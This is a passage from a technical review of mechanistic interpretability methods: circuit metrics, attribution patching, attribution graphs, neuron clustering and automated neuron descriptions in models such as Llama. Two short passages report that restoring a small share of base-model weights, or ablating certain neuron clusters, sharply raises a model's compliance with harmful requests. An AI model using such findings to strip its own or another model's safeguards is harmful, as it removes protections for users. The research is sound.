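completeness = (m(not C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, so a lower number is better, which makes the name confusing.

Faithfulness and completeness are both worth reporting because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour while missing redundant parts of the mechanism. In the network where either neuron is enough, suppose the circuit is a alone and ablation switches a neuron to its counterfactual value. Keeping only a gives y = 1, so faithfulness is 1, a perfect score. Removing only a also gives y = 1, because the other neuron is still active, so completeness is 1, the worst value it can have here.

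### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora, Wu and colleagues applied these measures to Llama 3.1 8B on a standard test of grammar. The prompts came in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the next word should be "are" or "is". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored components on 300 training pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two components.

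Circuits found with integrated gradients were about 100 times smaller when made of MLP activations than when made of MLP outputs. The activations are the values of individual neurons, while the outputs are the coordinates of the vector that the whole block adds to the residual stream, which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that neurons give smaller circuits because they form a privileged basis. Earlier work had mostly compared sparse autoencoders with the outputs, which made individual units look less useful than they are.

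On this test, using integrated gradients to score components still gave somewhat smaller circuits for sparse autoencoder features than for neurons. RelP closed the gap, with about 200 neurons enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. It also needed only one backward pass per example, while integrated gradients used ten. RelP improved the results only slightly for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs and not at all for those trained on the residual stream.

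The final evaluation used real ablations on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on RelP's simplifications being accurate. The comparison between neurons and outputs also held in two Gemma 2 models. However, the task is narrow, with templated sentences and a choice between two forms of the same verb.

### Rankings on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers more tasks but larger components. It tests how well methods rank attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or the connections between them, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include the sentences about John and Mary, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. One measure averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and another averages how far faithfulness is from 1.

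Arora, Wu and colleagues report that for connections in Llama 3.1, the average distance from 1 was 0.08 for RelP and 0.74 for a random ranking. Two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16. Plain attribution patching, the simplest method, also scored 0.08, so RelP no longer had an advantage over it on this test.

For whole heads and MLP blocks the order is quite different. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tuned and reran many of the methods, and their validation results give these averages over twelve combinations of model and task:

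| Method | Backward passes per example | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 5 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 10 | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 |
| Repairing each component in turn | none | 0.28 |
| Damaging each component in turn | none | 1.15 |

A random ranking scores about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain most of the model. AttnLRP, a relative of RelP that lets gradients flow through the attention weights, did as well as integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes. But freezing the attention weights can't be RelP's only problem, because a version of RelP that doesn't freeze them reached only 0.85.

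The last two rows are surprising because they use real interventions, which attribution patching tries to approximate, yet they did worse than the better gradient methods. Damaging components ranked them less well than those methods did, and repairing them was barely better than chance. A likely reason is that a circuit is a set of components, and intervening on one at a time can miss those that are redundant or depend on each other. A method can therefore approximate patching poorly and still be a good way to choose a circuit.

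The methods' results differed mainly for MLP blocks, and much less for attention heads. This is a problem for anyone trying to find important neurons, because MLP blocks consist of neurons.

### Models with planted circuits

High faithfulness shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour, but in an ordinary model nobody knows the true circuit to compare it with. To make this comparison possible, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of small transformers whose circuits they knew in advance.

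Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of any trained model. Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers to follow the same programs. During training, they swapped activations between two inputs, made the matching swap in the program, and penalised any difference between the two results. They also swapped activations that had no counterpart in the program and penalised any change in the output, which stops the model from computing part of the result outside the planted circuit.

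They compared five methods on 16 of these models. ACDC, which tests connections with actual interventions, did well, and attribution patching with integrated gradients was competitive. Plain attribution patching did poorly. These results support averaging the slope over several points, but the models are tiny, each performs one task, and the planted parts are heads and MLP blocks. The training also removes the overlapping and redundant mechanisms that make real models hard to analyze. Failure on these models is therefore stronger evidence against a method than success is evidence that it would find the right neurons in Llama.

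### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues published in September 2026, learns the scores by training them. Every component starts with a score of 0. At each step the method picks a random budget k and gives every component a mask value between 0 and 1:

mask = sigmoid(score + c)

The constant c is the same for all components and makes the mask values add up to k. The model then runs with each activation set to

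mask × normal value + (1 − mask) × value on the counterfactual input

The method measures how far the right answer leads and uses gradients to adjust the scores to increase that lead. One set of scores has to work for every budget, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones, like the nesting dolls the method is named after.

This procedure tests each component while many others are partly ablated, unlike a single-component experiment, so the scores can reflect how components work together. It is closely related to the older methods. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the first step of simple gradient training gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients, shifted so that the scores average zero. The improvement comes from the later steps. On heads and MLP blocks, a version without learning averaged 1.33, and training on 500 examples raised this to 2.06. On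 connections, the method led the benchmark's public leaderboard in September with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the intact model does, so an average of 5.6 means it favours that answer more than five times as strongly. The training objective rewards this, and one way to achieve it is to leave out components that work against the right answer. The resulting circuit therefore identifies helpful components very well but gives a less accurate picture of what the model normally does.

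Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise the problem and add a measure called compactness, which is how often the right answer still ranks above the alternative, with more weight given to small circuits. For heads and MLP blocks, Matryoshka attribution scored 0.48, hardly more than the 0.47 of integrated gradients with ten points. For connections, it scored about 0.83 and integrated gradients scored 0.93, although a variant of Matryoshka attribution that trained more often on small budgets largely closed that gap.

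The same approach can rank pieces of the weights. Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, with the base model it was trained from. They learned which rows of the weight matrices to restore to their base-model values, using a second model's ratings of the answers as the training signal. Restoring 1% of the weights raised a measure of compliance with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. This is strong evidence that those rows matter for refusal, but it does not explain what any individual row does.

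### Where the estimates fail

Attribution patching is exact only if the output changes in a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out the error. For a single activation it is

error = ½ × δ² × curvature + a remainder

where the curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. One might expect the curvature to come from the neuron's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found instead that it comes mostly from the layers that follow. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse.

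One extra backward pass gives the right curvature. Dividing the size of the first error term by that of the estimate gives a reliability score. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that even its sign may be wrong. Zhang and Wang propose estimating every effect with little compute and correcting only the doubtful estimates. In Llama 3.1 8B, applying the patch in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

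Measuring at one point isn't enough when an output saturates, meaning that it rises with a neuron's activation and then levels off, as in y = min(1, 2a). Going from a = 1 to a = 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, but at a = 1 both the slope and the curvature are 0, so the neuron seems irrelevant even after the correction. Integrated gradients gets the right answer because it also measures the slope below a = 0.5. Attention heads often saturate when nearly all their weight is on one position. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár and colleagues handle this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after a patch and using gradients only for the steps that follow.

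They also describe failures from cancellation, where a component may raise the output along one path and lower it along another by nearly as much. The estimated total is then a small difference between two large numbers, and a modest error in either can hide a real effect. To reduce this problem, they drop random parts of the gradient during the backward pass so that the two paths cancel less. To check for components they still missed, they patch random groups of low-scoring ones together and see whether the output changes.

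A better approximation cannot settle which baseline to use. Suppose again that a neuron's activation is 5 on English text and 6 on French, and that its slope is the same throughout. Its score on a French prompt is six times as large when measured from zero as when measured from an English prompt. Both scores are correct, but the first measures the effect of setting the activation to zero, and the second measures the effect of changing it to its English value. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

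Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their scores are correct. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient. SHAP scores a feature by its average contribution across every possible order of adding the features. They then increased 116 features one at a time and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

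For a probe with a hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.80. Their correlation with the size of the measured effects was never above 0.28, and they didn't reliably predict the direction of those effects. The test is limited because the scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure the model's own output, and a probe can rely on information that the model ignores. The low correlations therefore don't show how well attribution methods work when applied directly to the model. They do show that three methods can produce similar rankings because they share assumptions about the same wrong target.

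Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they would know which features had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the scores identified the affected features fairly well, at 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentiment word, the result was 0.52. A feature that becomes inactive after an edit is easy to miss if one looks only at the edited sentence.

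### Important neurons without obvious meanings

Even an accurate score doesn't show what a component represents. In the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the neuron with the highest score just before the verb was number 11,158 in layer 30 of Llama. Its strongest positive activations were on the English word "it", and its strongest negative ones were on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora, Wu and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the neuron has to do with singular nouns and third-person pronouns.

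Other neurons were harder to interpret. For one of the highest-scoring neurons at the subject noun, the automatic description of the positive pole was about production processes in chemistry, while the description of the negative pole listed French words such as "pourrait" and "va". These are third-person singular verb forms, which might explain why the neuron matters for agreement, but its score provides no evidence for that explanation.

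## Tracing groups of components that act together

To learn how neurons work together, researchers trace which earlier components determine a neuron's activation and which later ones depend on it. Scores alone are not enough, because two neurons can have the same score even if one detects a singular subject and the other passes on what an earlier neuron detected.

### Removing connections one at a time

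Researchers first traced these groups by hand, one patching experiment at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the work with an algorithm called ACDC. The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the procedure. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges are the connections between them. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it replaces the signal on one incoming edge with the signal from a corrupted input and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they hardly change, ACDC permanently deletes that edge and tests the next one.

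On tasks such as completing the sentences about John and Mary, ACDC recovered most of the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. But because ACDC deletes edges one at a time, it can leave out redundant components. In the two-neuron network where either neuron is enough, it deletes whichever neuron it tests first and keeps the other, so the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

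ACDC also has to run the model for every edge, which is feasible for edges between heads and whole blocks but not between individual neurons. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that a circuit is the same at every position. For example, a neuron that matters at the word "Dallas" may have no effect at the end of the question.

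### Scoring a connection with a gradient

Gradients make neuron-level edges affordable. Arora, Wu and colleagues, who found the small agreement circuits in Llama, score edges with RelP, the same simplified gradients they use for neurons. For a neuron s and a later neuron t,

edge score = activation of s × slope of t's activation with respect to s

This estimates how much of t's activation comes from s. Multiplying that share by t's own attribution score gives the edge's contribution to the final output, which they call the flow:

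flow = (edge score / activation of t) × attribution score of t

Suppose s has an activation of 2 and the slope is 1.5, so the edge score is 3. If t's activation is 4, s supplies three quarters of it. If t's attribution score is 0.8, the flow along the edge is three quarters of that, or 0.6. Dividing the edge score by t's activation also works for negative activations, so an edge score of −3 into a neuron with an activation of −4 still gives three quarters.

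The slope can include or exclude routes from s to t that pass through other neurons. Excluding them gives the direct effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested both versions and integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement, and the direct effect did best. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept the edges with the largest scores, and dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. About 100,000 edges, too many for a person to read, were enough for a faithfulness above 80%. They describe these edges as 10% of the candidates, although 1,000 neurons form at most about 500,000 pairs, which would make it 20%.

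### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which draw such connections for a single prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the components active on that prompt, and the likely next tokens. Each edge has a weight that measures the direct effect of one node on another. The components are features learned by a second network that imitates the MLP blocks, so the graph also includes nodes for whatever that network fails to reproduce. They note that one could use neurons instead. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to the number that determines whether it becomes active, so the graph fully accounts for the feature's activity as long as the attention weights stay fixed.

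Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a small model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features that promote the first letter of each word, and meet at features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it mostly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, which the method holds constant. The graph can therefore show which information moved between positions, but not why.

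Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make sense of them, researchers group nodes that seem to have the same function into "supernodes" and name each one.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-studied graph is for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic used learned features to find a two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues later looked for the same route in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

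They wrote 50 questions of this kind and started the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token should be the capital. They then traced back from the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of the total. For Dallas this gave 257 neurons. From these they chose 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions in an automatically written catalogue. They sorted the 23 into six groups: "Dallas" (two neurons), "Texas" (two), "state" (six), "capital" (six), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

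The neurons' layers fit the proposed route. The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the "Texas" neurons in layers 6 and 21, the "say a capital" neurons in layers 17 to 23, and the "say Austin" neurons in the last two layers.

To test the groups, Arora, Wu and colleagues multiplied the activations in each one by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. For five groups, this changed the top answer as expected from the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The model may hardly need the word "state" to answer the question, or other neurons among the 257 may carry the same information.

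A factor of −4 can push neurons well outside their normal range, so a gentler experiment on one neuron is more convincing. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 had the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group, and the description of its negative pole refers to the word "is" in passages about state capitals. Arora, Wu and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice the normal value on all 50 questions. On most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". The model therefore has the state as an intermediate result, and this neuron helps turn it into a capital.

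### The neurons left out of the story

The six groups contain 9% of the neurons that the tracing returned. The other 234 neurons also passed the threshold, but the account of the circuit doesn't cover what they do.

Choosing neurons by their descriptions makes the circuit look more readable than it is and weakens one of the paper's arguments. Arora, Wu and colleagues call it striking that their groups match the categories from Claude, a different model. But they knew those categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and with so many to choose from, some would probably have fitted. The steering results are better evidence, since they show that the chosen groups affect the answer. Steering groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons would show whether the readable ones affect it differently.

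The same paper has direct evidence that selecting neurons by their descriptions can discard important ones. On 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. The negative pole of neuron 10,677 in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists, so anyone choosing by description would have passed over it. As a check, they also searched for neurons that track the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which should be of little use in decimal addition, and found none that did much better than chance. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be chance results of searching many neurons.

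They also removed 12 neurons by hand before analysing any circuit. These neurons are always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, so they seemed uninformative about any particular task. That is a fair reason to leave them out of an explanation of a task involving capitals, but they may still be important.

Seven of the 12 appear in the results of another experiment, in which a user mentions a personal detail and the model fills in the user's gender in an imaginary Wikipedia entry. None of the seven has a description. Each accounted for about 3% to 14% of the output on average, but these shares can't be added together because a single path may run through several of the neurons. On the examples with the answers "male" and "female", six of the seven scored higher than any described neuron in the same results. A neuron can be active on every text and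 still contribute different amounts to different answers. For six of the seven, an example with the answer "non-binary" scored lower than another example at least 95% of the time.

### Grouping neurons by what they do

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, replaces the manual choice with an automatic procedure. It starts from the same kind of traced circuit and gives each neuron an attribution profile with two lists for every prompt. The first list contains the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each input token, and the second contains the neuron's contribution to each likely next token.

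Earlier descriptions relied mostly on the token where a neuron is active and on its immediate effect on the logits. To find out how much this misses, Arora, Wu and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama and examined the passages that activated them most. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position.

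The next step is to measure how similar two neurons are. For each prompt, ADAG compares their input lists and their output lists, sets negative similarities to zero, and combines the two numbers:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

ADAG combines the input similarity and output similarity of two neurons by taking their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. With an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get zero. ADAG averages the result over all prompts in which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into a number of clusters that the researchers choose. With 64 clusters on the capitals questions, practically no pair within a cluster had opposite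 effects on every output. With standard clustering methods, 10% to 23% of pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every output.

ADAG names the clusters last. It averages the profiles in each cluster, and a language model proposes descriptions of the inputs and, separately, of the outputs. A second model predicts the scores from each description alone, and ADAG grades the description by the correlation between the predicted and true scores. ADAG keeps the best input description and the best output description, and another model condenses them into a short label. The same prompts are used to write and grade the descriptions, so a good grade shows that a description summarises those prompts well, but not that it would hold for new ones.

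*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes each feature first and then asks a language model to group the descriptions. The method presents the 50 most influential features, adds the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge groups and drop irrelevant ones. On 15 graphs, its groups matched or slightly beat human ones on automatic measures, at a cost of about $0.05 to $0.60 per graph. A feature with a bad description will probably end up in the wrong group or in none, whereas ADAG can group a neuron without describing it first. The instructions also discourage groups for uninformative patterns such as punctuation, so the method, like choosing by hand, is somewhat biased towards readable components.

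### How good the names are

Arora, Wu and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question. The average grades for inputs were nearly equal, at 0.774 for ADAG and 0.779 for the expert. ADAG did better on outputs, with 0.812 against the expert's 0.648, although it had 20 attempts at each description.

These grades are weak evidence of whether a group matters. The machine's highest-graded input description, at 0.981, was for "state", the only group that had no effect on the top answer in the earlier steering test. Its lowest-graded, at 0.437, was for "say Austin", which did have an effect.

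The more demanding test is to ablate whole clusters. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. These are some of the results with ADAG's own clusters and labels:

| Ablated cluster | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |
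| Las Vegas Nevada | Austin 96.9%, Texas 1.4% |

The word "not" in a label marks a cluster that suppresses something, and removing this one made "Austin" slightly more likely, as expected from its label. Arora, Wu and colleagues ablated 25 clusters on this question, and the probability of "Austin" stayed above 94% for 22 of them. Many of those 22 have labels about other states. This suggests that a good part of the 234 unexplained neurons may be suppressing answers or responding weakly to places not in the question.

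A cluster that hardly matters on one question can matter on another. Removing the "state name bias" cluster lowered "Austin" by only two points. On a question whose right answer was "Atlanta", the model still ranked "Georgia" higher after most ablations, but removing this cluster put "Atlanta" first.

In other cases the label is wrong or too narrow. Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, where ablating a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" on the Dallas question cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. They describe this cluster as a broad one for capitals. The labels are also unstable. *ADAG* includes two sets of labels for the Llama clusters, and one cluster is labelled "Los Angeles California" in the first set and "state tokens" in the second.

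The label on a cluster of neurons can be a poor guide to what steering it does. In a test on medical advice, a known prompt got Llama to recommend taking unidentified pills 28% of the time, according to the judge used. Arora, Wu and colleagues sorted the neurons into 20 clusters and steered each one. Removing the 13 neurons of "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful replies to 88%, which fits the name, although 21% of the replies were now incoherent. Doubling "safety refusal trigger" raised harmful replies to 66%, although its name suggests they should fall. Someone who relied on that label to make the model safer could have made it less safe. Removing "urgent medication reminders" reduced harmful replies to zero, but the researchers think this cluster deals with following instructions in general.

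### When the group has a name and its members do not

A group can be easier to name than its members because averaging their responses weakens what they don't share. For example, three neurons might all respond to "Dallas", but one also responds to a surname, another to a brand of beer and the third to a type of oil. No short description fits any one of them well. In their average, the response to "Dallas" keeps its full strength, while the response to each of the other things falls to a third.

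Arora, Wu and colleagues note that in their hand-made groups in Llama, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un". The neurons in each group have Dallas or Austin in common on the question being traced, but they may have little in common on other texts. A group's name therefore depends on the set of prompts, and a cluster labeled using 50 questions about capitals may need a different label elsewhere.

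Some jobs may require a group of components acting together. Arora, Wu and colleagues prompted Llama for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons carried information about the language, but none controlled the language of the answer by itself. The researchers also found neurons for "hot" and for temperature, but no single neuron for the relation "opposite of".

A group can also be harder to describe than its members, as the addition problems show. Individual neurons have exact roles in addition, such as responding to sums that end in 1. *ADAG* sorted the neurons for the same task into 256 clusters, and four of those in the circuit for 18 + 24 received the identical label "not[correct sums]", which hardly describes a step in a calculation. Other clusters had informative labels but little influence. The cluster labeled "sums near 42" contributes mainly when the sum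 is around 40 or 140, but removing it left the probability of "42" at 93.8%. Neither removing nor doubling any single cluster changed the answer.

The labels may still be accurate. When Arora, Wu and colleagues removed a cluster associated with even sums, the probabilities of "41" and "43" rose to 2.8% and 1.5%, compared with almost zero under nearly every other ablation. The cluster seems to help rule out odd answers, as its label implies, while many other clusters support "42" for different reasons.

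## Naming a component from the text that activates it

The most common way to name a component is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and work out what they have in common. This took an expert 3.6 minutes per neuron in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, describing just the positive or just the negative activations of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions, and need an automatic way to check them.

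### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and collected the passages with the neuron's highest activations.
2. GPT-4 received these passages, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description.
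3. GPT-4, now acting as a simulator, received only the description and some other passages, and predicted the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and a score near 0 means the two are unrelated. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score was 0.15. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons. Scores also fell sharply for larger models, according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

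The score depends on which passages the simulator is tested on. Bills and colleagues used five with very high activations and five random ones, which makes it easy to miss a description that is too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the description "the word stop" will predict activity on every "stop" and can still score well.

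Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* why a score based on random passages may not reflect an error in a neuron's description. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of the description is wrong. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) of including it, so the error would almost never affect the score.

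### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) treat a description as a way to sort passages into those that activate a component and those that don't. They worked with sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on nearly all text, so a good description has to exclude nearly all passages.

In the detection test, a language model reads the description and a passage and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the description covers. A description that names the right word but leaves out the context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Both tests take much less compute than simulation.

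Paulo and colleagues also varied which passages they showed the describing model. Using only the passages that activated the component most strongly gave concise descriptions that often didn't fit weaker activations. Sampling evenly across the whole range of activation strengths sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be useful.

To see how one might grade a neuron's description, suppose the neuron is active on 200 of 10,000 passages, and the description fits 400 passages, including 150 of those 200.

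| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Description doesn't fit | 50 | 9,550 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of fitting passages that activate the neuron, 150/400 = 0.375. Recall is the share of activating passages that the description fits, 150/200 = 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.375 × 0.75 / (0.375 + 0.75) = 0.5

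Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the description is correct for about 97% of the passages, while predicting that the neuron is never active would be correct for about 98%. Many detection tests avoid this problem by using equal numbers of active and inactive passages. On such a test, this description would be correct for 75% of the active passages and 97.4% of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of about 86%. But in ordinary text, five out of eight passages that fit the description do not activate the neuron.

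One remedy is to test descriptions on near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes up to 50 passages per feature in which that feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. It also uses separate texts for writing and testing the descriptions.

### Writing better descriptions

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce improved descriptions by generating many and keeping the best. For each pole of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions. A small simulator, also fine-tuned, scored each description on 20 top-activating passages and five random ones. The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

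The passages that most strongly activated neuron 8,883 in the last layer included a legal notice in capitals, a Russian sentence about datasets and an Italian one about dark matter. The description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. Another description, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", scored 0.86. A low score can therefore mean only that nobody has tried the right description yet.

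On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61 on new passages, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could use the simulator to revise each description, but made only about three attempts per neuron. The simulator may also have given the automatic descriptions higher scores because it had been trained on similar ones. With a larger model that had no such training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The scores therefore depend substantially on which model is used as the simulator.

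Choi and colleagues warn that their descriptions cover only a neuron's strongest activations. They sometimes found that a neuron mattered for a particular answer even though its activation was below that range. If such a description is used to label a circuit, it may not apply to what the neuron is doing on that prompt.

A single description also fits polysemantic neurons poorly. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model write a broad description that includes every plausible pattern. A second model breaks this into single conditions, and a clustering step merges those with similar meanings. For each resulting meaning, another model writes a description and revises it based on its score, for about five rounds.

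The clustering found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the studied layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in those of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts are hard to interpret because the clustering groups the written conditions, so a longer first description could produce more meanings even if the neuron were no different. Revising the descriptions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10 compared with a version that skipped revision. Both versions split the neuron into the same meanings, so the gain is evidence for revising and not for splitting.

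The describing model can also run experiments. Bau Lab describes MAIA, a system in which a model proposes inputs, examines the activations and then plans further tests. Research agents have since described neurons in Qwen models.

### Testing GPT-4's best descriptions

Huang and colleagues checked whether the best descriptions from the original GPT-4 procedure were accurate. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons (about the top 0.6%) whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8.

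Their observational test measures whether a neuron is active on all the text that fits its description and no other text. To look for text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and use each in a sentence. To look for the opposite error, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits the description. They then checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

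GPT-4's descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information, but they were often wrong. For instance, a neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to "1959" but not to "2003", and it was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

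The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original scores. A weak correlation is expected because all the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, but it means a score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one of 0.82. Combining neurons with similar descriptions didn't help much either. A linear probe on 16 such neurons reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

The intervention test checks whether the model uses the neuron for the concept in its description. Suppose the description is "years", and the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers replace the neuron's activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001".

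Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. About 80,000 descriptions, or 27% of the total, involve these concepts. The researchers patched groups of neurons, starting with those whose descriptions matched the concept and had the highest scores. For comparison, they patched groups of the same size made up of either random neurons or the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test inputs.

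On most tasks, neurons chosen by description changed the answer as predicted about as often as random neurons did. Neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. Redundancy among neurons can't fully explain this failure, because patching the neurons chosen by activation worked, which shows that relevant neurons existed and GPT-4's descriptions didn't identify them. In the first layer, the top 20% of the neurons chosen by activation accounted for 80% of the effect. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the descriptions, since the activation method chose neurons using the same inputs as the test.

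They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This may not hold for newer models, since changing one neuron in Llama switched many answers from a state capital to the state.

Some of the trouble comes from the ambiguity of English descriptions. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. They suggest that a programming language might work better. A program could precisely describe a neuron that responds to "ab", but it is hard to see how one would describe a neuron that responds to text about reinforcement learning.

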